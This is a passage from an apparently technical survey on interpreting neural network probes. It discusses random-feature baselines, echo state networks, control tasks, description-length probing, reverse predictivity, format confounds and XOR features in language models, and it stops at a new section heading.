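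Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved a general bound of this kind in *Approximate is Good Enough*. Making every parity of n bits readable with an R² of at least ρ takes at least ρ·2^n features, even if the features are random. The bound applies to squared error and does not directly limit classification accuracy. They could not prove an equally strong bound for accuracy because, as they showed, doing so would have settled a long-standing problem about the size of simple circuits.

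Some targets are hard for random features but easy for trained networks. Yehudai and Shamir used a single ReLU neuron with d normally distributed inputs as the target. They proved that for the mean squared error to be at most 1/50, the number of random features multiplied by the largest readout weight must grow exponentially with d. Gradient-based training can learn a single neuron, although most of the theorems they cite for this leave out the bias. The neuron in their proof is extremely steep, with a weight vector of length d³, or a million for d = 100. Kamath and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that the number of features itself must grow exponentially, even if the readout weights can be arbitrarily large.

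Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, found a similar gap for classification with the hinge loss, a common training loss for classifiers. Their targets are parities of k bits out of n. For any features fixed in advance, some parity requires the number of features or the size of the readout weights to grow exponentially with k. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns the same parities, because in half of the training inputs the k relevant bits all have the same value. This correlates each of those bits with the label, so the network picks them out in the first training step.

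Parity is also hard to learn through training without such a hint. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that standard methods fail to learn the parity of all the inputs when the number of inputs is moderately large, although solving linear equations recovers it from few examples.

### Fitting a sample and reading a concept

A linear readout of a random layer can fit any labeling of a finite sample and still fail to predict the concept on new data. Suppose a researcher records 4,096 random ReLU features with random biases for each of 1,600 inputs, and each input has 20 entries of ±1. Because there are more features than inputs, a readout can reach 100% training accuracy on any labels if the feature vectors are in general position.

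The researcher tries two concepts, "the first two entries agree" and "the product of all 20 entries is positive". Both the number of features (4,096) and the number of examples (1,600) lie between 20² = 400 and 20³ = 8,000. As a rough guide, the results of Ghorbani and colleagues imply that the readout should recover quadratic concepts but not more complicated ones. So on new inputs, it should do well at telling whether the first two entries agree, but its accuracy should stay near 50% for the product of all 20.

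Held-out accuracy distinguishes the two concepts, but a high score shows only that a linear probe can learn the concept from the features. A probe can learn many simple concepts even from random features.

### Echo state networks

The same idea works for sequences. An *echo state network* is a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and keeps a state vector h as a running summary. Only its readout is trained. The general approach of training a readout on a fixed dynamical system is *reservoir computing*. Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, write the update as

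h_(t+1) = (1 − a) ⊙ h_t + a ⊙ f(W_rec h_t + W_in u_(t+1)),
o_(t+1) = W_out h_(t+1) + b_out.

Here u is the input, o is the output, f is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The matrices W_rec and W_in are random and fixed. Training changes only W_out and b_out.

The *leak rate* a sets how fast each entry of the state changes. With a = 0.1, an entry keeps 90% of its old value at each step, and with a = 1 it keeps none directly. Ueda and colleagues drew a different leak rate for each entry, so some entries changed quickly and others slowly.

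A useful state should depend on the recent input and not on the network's starting state. A network has the *echo state property* if two copies that start in different states but receive the same inputs converge to the same state. For a single tanh unit with recurrent weight r and a = 1, each step multiplies the difference between two copies by at most |r|. If r = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the difference remains after ten steps. If r = 0.99, as much as 90% can remain, so the unit also retains information about older inputs for longer.

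For a whole network, designers use the *spectral radius*, the largest absolute eigenvalue of W_rec, in a similar way. Ueda and colleagues report that performance is usually best with a value just below 1. If the value is much smaller, past inputs fade from the state too quickly, and if it is too large, the state becomes chaotic and a readout can hardly generalize. A spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee the echo state property, because a matrix can stretch some differences between states for a few steps even if all its eigenvalues are small. For tanh units with a = 1, a sufficient condition is that W_rec shortens every vector by at least some fixed factor.

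### What random networks can do with language

Ueda and colleagues trained echo state networks to predict the next token on about 100 million words of text. They then tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, so guessing scores 50%. The networks scored from 56.2% with 1,024 state entries to 60.5% with 65,536. GPT-2, an early transformer language model, scored 58.7% when they trained it from scratch on the same text. An LSTM, a recurrent network with trained internal weights, scored 67.8%.

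A readout of random dynamics can therefore pick up some grammar. But making the network 64 times larger added only about four points, and the comparison with GPT-2 makes the random networks look too good, because training used a single pass through the text, which was too little for this transformer. OpenAI's original GPT-2, trained on far more text, scored 82.2%.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and feed-forward layers of transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the input embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final activation into a prediction. They also trained the output layer alone, the setup closest to a linear probe on an untrained network. The table gives median accuracies for transformers with two layers and 1,024-entry activations.

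| Task | Output layer only | Input embeddings and output layer | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199, new pairs | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding the value that follows a given marker | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

In modular addition, the trained output layer gave the right answer for 47.9% of the training pairs but only 0.4% of new pairs, about the 0.5% expected from guessing among 199 answers. It had fitted many of the training pairs without making the sum readable. Balanced parentheses, by contrast, were largely readable from the random layers with only the output layer trained.

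Training the input embeddings as well changes what the frozen layers receive as input. Zhong and Andreas found that the trained embeddings concentrate activations in a few directions in which the random layers already compute something close to the task. This worked less well for tasks that need many directions. When random transformers had to memorize arbitrary associations, they got 4.5% right, compared with 80.5% for fully trained ones of the same width. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with 512-entry activations produced largely grammatical text, but its prediction loss was only about equal to that of a fully trained transformer with 32-entry activations.

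The successful random transformers also contained structures that researchers look for in trained ones. In the marker task, one attention head linked each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer used that link to find the answer. Fully trained transformers solve such tasks with a similar pair of heads, known as an induction head. Training had never changed the weights of either head in the random transformer, so finding a recognizable mechanism in a layer does not by itself show that training shaped the layer's weights.

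## Control experiments with untrained networks and random labels

Probes can decode many concepts even from random features, so a probe's score means little without a comparison. Researchers have devised several comparisons, each of which keeps part of the experiment fixed and changes the rest. What changes determines which of the four claims (decodability, training, use, belief) the result can support.

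| Control | Held fixed | Changed | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | architecture, examples, labels, type of probe | the network's weights | training |
| Random labels | activations, type of probe | the labels | decodability that goes beyond memorized words |
| Description length | activations, labels | the score, from accuracy to bits | decodability with little effort; training, if an untrained network needs more bits |
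| Reverse prediction | activations, labels | the direction of the regression | how much of the activation the concept accounts for; training, if an untrained network scores lower |
| Transfer | the fitted probe | the kind of input | decodability across conditions |
| Removing confounds | labels, type of probe | the examples or the activations | decodability of the concept itself, not of something that accompanies it |

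### Untrained networks

The gap between a probe's score on a trained network and its score on an untrained copy estimates what training added.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, applied Cover's idea to sentence encoders, which turn a sentence of any length into one vector. They combined pretrained 300-number word embeddings into 4,096-number sentence vectors in three ways. The first multiplied each word's embedding by a random matrix and pooled the results, for example by taking the largest value of each entry. The second used an LSTM with random weights, and the third used an echo state network. They trained only a logistic regression on the sentence vectors.

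They compared these random encoders with two trained ones. InferSent had been trained on sentence pairs that people labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, and SkipThought had trained for about a month to predict neighboring sentences. Over ten tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognizing paraphrases, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought averaged 0.4 points less than the best random encoder, although its older word embeddings put it at a disadvantage.

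Vector width explains part of this. In classifying questions by type, 300-dimensional word embeddings pooled over the sentence gave 81.5% accuracy, a random projection to 4,096 dimensions gave 88.8%, and InferSent gave 90.8%. A researcher who compared InferSent only with the pooled embeddings would credit its training with about nine points, but its lead over the random projection, which has the same width, is two points.

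Wieting and Kiela also ran probing tasks, which ask about the sentence itself. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Question about the sentence | Best random encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words does it contain? | 97.1 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| What is the tense of the main verb? | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 84.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
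| Are two adjacent words in the wrong order? | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Are two coordinate clauses in the wrong order? | 63.1 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Does one word not belong? | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

Random encoders nearly match or even beat the trained ones when single words are enough to determine the answer. They tend to do worse when the answer depends on word order. The random projection, which ignores order, was at chance in detecting swapped words. The echo state network did better than InferSent on that task, so even random recurrence retains some information about order. On the last question, the random encoders were at chance, but the trained ones were not far above 50% either.

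The "untrained" networks here had trained word embeddings, so the experiment isolates the effect of training the encoder. Its main result is that most of what the classifiers decoded was already in the embeddings. A claim that training made a concept decodable should therefore specify which part of the network the control randomized.

### Random labels and selectivity

A second control keeps the trained network but replaces the labels with random ones. It is meant to detect when a probe has memorized a label for each word, a problem that an ordinary held-out test can miss.

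In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model with two layers of LSTMs that read text in both directions, for parts of speech. The real task assigns one of 45 tags to every word in newspaper text. For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with about the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. A probe can succeed on the control task only by recognizing the word and recalling its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

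| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ greatly in how much they can memorize. The large nonlinear probe could have reached nearly all of its accuracy by memorization. Even the ordinary linear probe gets 71.2% on random tags, probably because a few thousand common words make up most of the text. Shrinking the probes reduced memorization and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, mostly did not help.

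On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large nonlinear probe got 92.3% accuracy. It got 93.0% when an arbitrary rule instead attached each word to itself, the first word or the last word, so its selectivity was −0.7.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. The second layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points above the untrained LSTM's, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the untrained LSTM, so a probe there can rely on it, while a probe on the second layer must use other information.

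An LSTM with random weights has a selectivity of 20.6, so when Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property, "encode" can only mean "make decodable". To support a claim about training, the researcher has to compare the selectivity of the trained network with that of the untrained one.

A random-label control also tests only the shortcut it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning lead to success when patched in. The obvious shortcut in that setting is position rather than word identity, because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control therefore gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against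 the shuffled labels, all 50 main probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 in AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore detect something about the individual states beyond their position.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a baseline is needed but object to using the control task as one. The control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. They object that this compares part-of-speech tagging with a task that hardly resembles language.

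They also object to choosing a weaker probe on purpose. If a probe predicts the labels with an average loss of L bits, then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

so each probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the concept Z and the activation h. The most accurate probe (measured by loss) gives the tightest bound. Someone who wants to know how much information the activations hold, and who rejects a better probe because it is less selective, is choosing the worse estimate.

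This is right if the question is how much information the activations contain. But even an untrained language model's activations generally determine the prompt, so an ideal probe would decode any concept determined by the prompt equally well from a trained network and a random one, making the comparison useless. To find out what training contributed, we need a measure that accounts for what the probe itself contributes.

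Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, is a crude measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains labels by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe tested, which contradicted the study's other results. The paper suggests that control tasks rest on a doubtful assumption, that activations contain nothing relevant to random labels. Activations do contain word identity, which determines the random tag. High control accuracy can therefore come partly from the network, and subtracting it penalizes the probe for reading information the activations contain.

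### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow a probe of any size but penalize larger ones. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe that gave the correct label a probability p, sending that label would take −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. But Bob does not have the probe, so Alice must also use bits to convey it.

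Their *online code* does this without sending any weights.

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and they repeat the last two steps with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

The total is short if the probe does well after seeing few examples. A second method, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, which take more bits the more precisely they must be set.

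Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large nonlinear probe. Sending the roughly 950,000 training labels without a model would take about 5,200 kilobits. The table gives the online code lengths.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
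| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

The probe predicts random tags more accurately than real part-of-speech tags from the embedding layer. An embedding that ignores context identifies the word, which is enough to predict its random tag, but does not show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was never shorter for them. The variational code also removed units that the probe did not need, leaving between 33 and 75 in each of the probe's two hidden layers for real tags and between 137 and 481 for random tags.

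They also compared trained ELMo with a version whose LSTM layers had random weights. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, encoding the labels took 462 kilobits given the word embeddings, 294 given the random layers and 192 given the first trained layer, with accuracies of 91.3%, 95.7% and 97.8% respectively. The effect of training is clearer in code length than in accuracy, but the random layers alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in code length. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, however, the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's trained second layer than for the random one.

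Description length therefore addresses part of Pimentel and colleagues' objection, because it does not require restricting the probe. But it still measures how easily a probe can read the labels.

### Why no baseline settles what the probe reads

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that beating these baselines does not show that activations contain grammatical structure. What they call the *context-only hypothesis* can always explain the result instead. It holds that the probe uses only the identities of the neighboring words and learns to infer the grammar from them.

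Researchers had tended to assume that a probe cannot identify a word's neighbors if it sees only that word's activation. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict a word's neighbors from its BERT activation, choosing among 8,282 words. At the best layers, the probes predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. For words two steps away, the figure was 24.2%. One word's activation thus contains fairly precise information about the words around it.

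They then went through four common baselines.

- Random vectors for each word contain no context, so real activations can beat them because they do.
- Random labels only measure memorization, so they do not test the hypothesis at all.
- Word embeddings without context lack the neighboring words, which is precisely the information in question.
- Untrained recurrent layers do mix in the neighbors. This makes them the strongest of the four, but a trained network may simply preserve the neighbors better, or preserve more useful ones.

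The argument would require a network identical to the trained one except for the concept, and nobody can build such a network without already knowing how the trained one represents everything else.

With up to 512 word pairs as training examples, a probe predicted which word depends on which better from context-free embeddings than from BERT's middle layer. If the middle layer made grammar explicit, its advantage should have been greatest when the probe had few examples. In ELMo, concatenating the embedding with itself, which adds no information, was enough for it to outperform the first LSTM layer until the probe had about 2,000 examples.

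The argument is a sound objection to concluding that a network contains syntax trees or anything as specific. It is a weaker objection to the claim that training made a concept easier to read. If the concept is easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained copy, training caused the difference, whatever the intermediate features are. Kunz and Kuhlmann take a similar position when they propose treating activations as features that are more or less helpful for learning a task.

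### Predicting the activation from the concept

An ordinary probe succeeds if one direction among hundreds tracks the concept, regardless of what the activation does in the other directions. A stricter test reverses the regression and measures how much of the activation the concept predicts.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, call this *reverse predictivity*. Let z be the vector of concepts and h the activation. They fit the best linear prediction Wz + μ of h and compute

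R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

This is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the concepts explains. For a single yes-or-no concept, W is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, and R²_rev measures its squared length relative to the total variance.

Forward and reverse regressions can give very different scores. Suppose an activation has 768 uncorrelated entries of equal variance, and 12 of them are the concepts. A forward probe, which predicts the concepts from the activation, recovers them perfectly, with an R² of 1. A reverse regression, which predicts the activation from the concepts, explains only 12/768, or 1.6%, of the activation's variance. Adding more unrelated entries leaves the forward score at 1 but pushes the reverse score toward 0, so width favors the forward probe. The reverse regression is also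 less likely to overfit, because it has only 12 weights and a constant for each entry it predicts.

#### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested this in a setting where they knew the right answer. They drew two numbers uniformly from a square, passed them through 256 random cosine functions, and fed the results to small ReLU networks. They left some networks with their random weights and trained the rest to make the two numbers linearly readable, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

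By a width of about 100, the forward R² of the random networks was close to 1, so it no longer distinguished them from trained ones. Reverse predictivity still did, since at a width of 1,024 it was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay and 0.78 for those trained without it, but leveled off near 0.2 for random networks. Weight decay matters because reading a concept from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights. Penalizing those weights makes training move the concept into directions with more variance.

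#### DINOv3 and its untrained control

They next studied DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles. Every scene contains four people and two animals, and the positions of all six give 12 numbers to predict from a 768-entry activation.

| Test | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
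| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The measured forward gap depends on the probe's penalty on large weights. The untrained network's activations vary much less than the trained network's, so the same penalty restricts its probe more. Tuning the penalty separately for each network doubled the untrained score from 0.33 to 0.66. Using the same penalty for both networks can therefore exaggerate the effect of training. The reverse scores hardly depend on the penalty, and they differ between the two networks by a factor of about ten.

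The highest possible reverse score was below 1, so 0.18 is not as low as it sounds. Twelve numbers can linearly predict variation in at most 12 directions, so the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the 12 directions where the activations vary most. In one of the two styles, this maximum was 0.61. Trained DINOv3 reached 35% of it and the untrained network reached 5%. Even after training, most of what DINOv3 computes about these scenes is not a linear function of where the figures stand.

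Kutluozen and colleagues found the same pattern in six vision transformers on the cartoon scenes and in two on photographs of faces. The largest of three DINOv3 models was the easiest to decode positions from, but positions accounted for a smaller share of its activations than in the other two (0.17, compared with 0.26 for the smallest model).

Their appendix also includes results on dSprites, a benchmark of simple shapes on a plain background. Trained DINOv3 had a better forward score there than the untrained network (0.42 against 0.16) but a far worse reverse score (0.09 against 0.61). The untrained network's activations varied in only about two directions on these images, and those directions happened to follow the shapes. In another test, a linear probe on the raw pixels of cartoon scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32, recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, and the positions predicted 17%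 of the pixel variance. Raw pixels therefore do about as well as DINOv3 on both measures. So a high reverse score does not by itself show learning, and it needs an untrained control as much as a forward score does.

#### Transfer to another visual style

In their third test, they averaged DINOv3's activations over the patches of the image and subtracted each style's average activation. They then trained a probe on scenes in one style and applied it to the other. Within a style, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 for the trained network and 0.51 for the untrained one. Across styles, it fell to 0.65 and 0.23. The gap between the networks stayed at about 0.4, which suggests that training produced directions for position that do not depend on how the scene is drawn.

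This did not hold for every network. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, transferred barely better than its untrained copy (0.34 against 0.31). An untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one, although its normalization layers make it an awkward control.

#### Encoding probes for correlated concepts

Shen and colleagues use reverse regression to separate concepts that occur together. Their *encoding probe* predicts a speech or text model's activations from several groups of features at once, such as speaker identity, speech sounds, acoustics, grammar and word meaning. To measure what one group contributes beyond the others, they remove it, refit the regression, and calculate how much the unexplained variance grows.

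An encoding probe predicts activations from concepts, which puts different concepts on a common scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, forward probes decode the speaker more accurately than the speech sounds. But removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe worsened its predictions more than removing the speaker did, so the sounds account for more of the activations.

The contrast was greatest in a version that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, a forward probe still decoded speech sounds above the baseline, but removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's predictors barely affected how well it predicted the activations. Removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. The method can also support a forward probe's result. Grammatical features improved the prediction of BERT's activations even when word embeddings were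 among the predictors, so the correlation between words and their grammatical categories does not explain everything that probes find. The size of a contribution depends on how many numbers describe each group of features and how detailed they are, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

### Probes that read the format of the text

The most damaging confounds can come from how researchers assemble their examples. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for each kind of reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

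Since each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, a probe that tells the benchmarks apart gets a perfect score without detecting reasoning. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, style and subject, and one offers two answer options while the others offer four. Accuracy was still nearly perfect when the test was limited to the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options was not the only clue.

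Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole separation, which is more than the test can show. The benchmark and the kind of reasoning coincide exactly in this data, so subtracting one also removes the other, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did have three distinct modes. They acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine signal. The experiment does show that a perfect score from this design is uninformative, because the data cannot distinguish differences in format from differences in reasoning.

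Random labels would not have exposed the problem. Each question occurs only once, so a probe trained on randomly labeled questions would score about 33% on new ones. Selectivity would then be about 67 points, which looks excellent. The solution is to change the data, using either deductive, inductive and abductive questions with the same format and vocabulary, or different kinds of reasoning within one benchmark. Probes for deception face a similar problem when the label can be inferred from the text alone.

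### The part of the network that no control tests

Like a plain probe score, none of these control results depends on what the network does after the probed layer. If the later weights that read a concept were set to zero, the network would stop using the concept, but the selectivity, the code length, the reverse R² and the lead over an untrained copy would not change.

Reverse predictivity measures how prominent a concept is, but a network can ignore a prominent concept and use one that is much less prominent. In the toy network with activation (x₁, x₂) and output x₁, each input accounts for half of the variance, but the network ignores x₂. Suppose the network instead stores x₂ at a tenth of its size and multiplies it by ten at the output, so that y = x₂. Then x₂ accounts for only about 1% of the variance but completely determines the output.

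Shen and colleagues describe their encoding probe as observational. If a concept is easier to decode from a trained network than from a properly matched untrained one, training caused the difference, but the network may still not use the concept.

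## Why trained networks carry information they do not need

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so it tends not to remove information from the activations if that information doesn't make the outputs worse. Some of this information comes from the input, and later layers pass it on. Some is a by-product of computations that serve another purpose. A probe can therefore decode concepts that the network doesn't need for its task.

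### Properties that could not help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training sets in which a chosen property was useless for the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, which left about 70,000 training pairs. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of unrestricted pairs, then probed both groups for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent for one encoder, an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its states; guessing would score 50.

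| Property | Word embeddings at the start | Trained on unrestricted pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making a property useless hardly changed how well a probe could decode it. Memorizing words cannot explain the scores, because the probe's training and test sentences had different target words. Between about a third (for subject number) and 60% (for tense) of the accuracy above chance came from the pretrained word embeddings, which had been trained on a different task. With random starting embeddings, accuracy fell but stayed above 60%. Both encoders in the comparison were trained, so we can't tell from it whether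 training made these properties decodable or the random starting weights already did.

Ravichander and colleagues also made an artificial task with strings of the letters a and b, in which one string "implies" another if both start with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c did not affect the answer, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Encoders with 10 to 600 units did the task about equally well, but the probe did worse on the smaller ones. Spare width therefore seems to be one reason networks retain irrelevant information.

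### What training strengthens and what it suppresses

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability before and after training. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, decoded color perfectly. It was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but well above chance for both. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of another. Probes on the same untrained layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

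Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless its decoding score was already perfect. The irrelevant features became harder to decode than before training, but could still be decoded better than chance. So training removes some unneeded information, but not all of it. Networks trained on different features resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other.

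Training can also suppress a useful feature. When color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet favored color, and shape became less decodable in some layers than it had been before training. Any shape information decoded from such a network may be left over from its untrained state.

A final experiment used a small network with 32 binary inputs. Half of them carried an easy feature, which a linear classifier can read from the input, and the other half carried a difficult one, which requires computing an XOR. When the easy feature predicted the label 80% of the time and the difficult one 90%, the network relied on the easy one. Probes decoded the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but they decoded the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it. This suggests that decoding a concept is better evidence of use when the concept is harder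 to compute. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), warns of the opposite error, in which an analysis misses difficult features that matter to behavior because easy ones dominate the activations.

### Alice, Bob and "not"

Large language models complicate that suggestion, because they make even some seemingly pointless XORs readable. The researcher Rohin Shah had suggested that when a model makes two features linearly readable, it may make their XOR readable too, even if it has no obvious need for it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), Sam Marks describes running an experiment to refute this and finding that Shah was right.

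The data were 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks ran them all through the language model LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the layer-14 activation, a vector with 5,120 entries, at the final period. Marks then trained a probe for each concept using logistic regression on 80% of the statements.

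The concept was "Alice XOR not", which holds if a statement starts with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both. Marks chose it because it has no natural meaning and no apparent use in predicting text. A linear probe still decoded it perfectly or almost perfectly on held-out statements. A perfect score on the training set would not have been evidence, because a linear probe in 5,120 dimensions can fit 2,400 examples even if their labels are random.

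The baseline for the XOR probe is 75% accuracy rather than 50%, because if "Alice" and "not" are each cleanly readable, a linear probe can also read whether at least one of them is present, which matches the XOR in three of the four combinations. The XOR remained readable when Marks centered the negated and unnegated statements separately, so that no linear probe could detect "not". The corresponding XOR was also readable in random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

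As a control, Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps many of their statistics but destroys what the model learned. Probes on this copy could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy. In this experiment, therefore, training made the XOR easier to decode.

The control was itself flawed, since some of its probes scored well below 50%. Marks attributed this to randomly splitting a small, balanced dataset. If more than half of the statements about India in the training set are true, more than half of those in the test set must be false, so a probe that learns "India means true" does worse than guessing.

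The XOR effect is not universal either. A participant in the discussion paired "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews on another model. Probes decoded each feature with over 90% accuracy but never exceeded 75% on the XOR, though the participant called this result tentative. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, another participant found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at training step 16,000.

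### How an XOR can spoil a probe's transfer

An XOR direction can mislead a probe for a different feature. Suppose we train a probe for a feature a only on inputs where another feature b is false. On those inputs, a XOR b always equals a, so nothing in the training data separates the two.

Write a and b as +1 for true and −1 for false, and let x = −ab, which is +1 when exactly one of them is true. Suppose the activation stores all three along perpendicular directions with sizes s_a, s_b and s_x, plus noise:

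h = (s_a·a, s_b·b, s_x·x) + noise.

Where b is false, x = a. The mean difference between inputs with a true and a false then points along (s_a, 0, s_x), a mixture of the directions for a and for a XOR b. With equal noise in all directions, logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data. Where b is true, x = −a, and the probe's average score for an input becomes

s_a·(s_a·a) + s_x·(−s_x·a) = (s_a² − s_x²)·a.

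If the directions have equal sizes, this is zero and the probe's accuracy is at chance. If the XOR direction is larger, the probe is systematically wrong. The table shows the probe's accuracies when the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of half of s_a.

| s_x / s_a | Accuracy where b is false, as in training | Accuracy where b is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
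| 0.8 | 99.5% | 71.3% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 99.9% | 24.1% |

A larger XOR direction improves accuracy under the training condition but damages transfer, so a held-out test under the same condition shows higher accuracy even as transfer gets worse. The feature b causes this problem even though it is not correlated with a in the training data, where b never varies. To rule the problem out, a researcher would have to vary every feature that can be decoded from the model.

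Real probes often transfer much better than the equal-size case predicts. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, probably because basic features vary more than their XORs. In a principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them, "not" appeared on the first component and "Alice" on the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. In the formula, a direction's size affects both the probe's weight and the activation, so an XOR direction half as large as the direction for feature a cancels only a quarter of a's contribution. One participant still doubted that the measured differences were large enough to explain the good transfer.

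Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a related reason in a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs. Both a basic feature and an XOR could be read from its hidden layer, but based on the readout weights Newgas gives, reading the XOR requires weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Penalizing large weights in a probe will therefore usually favor the basic feature, though some forms of penalty can favor the XOR.

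### Negation as a real case

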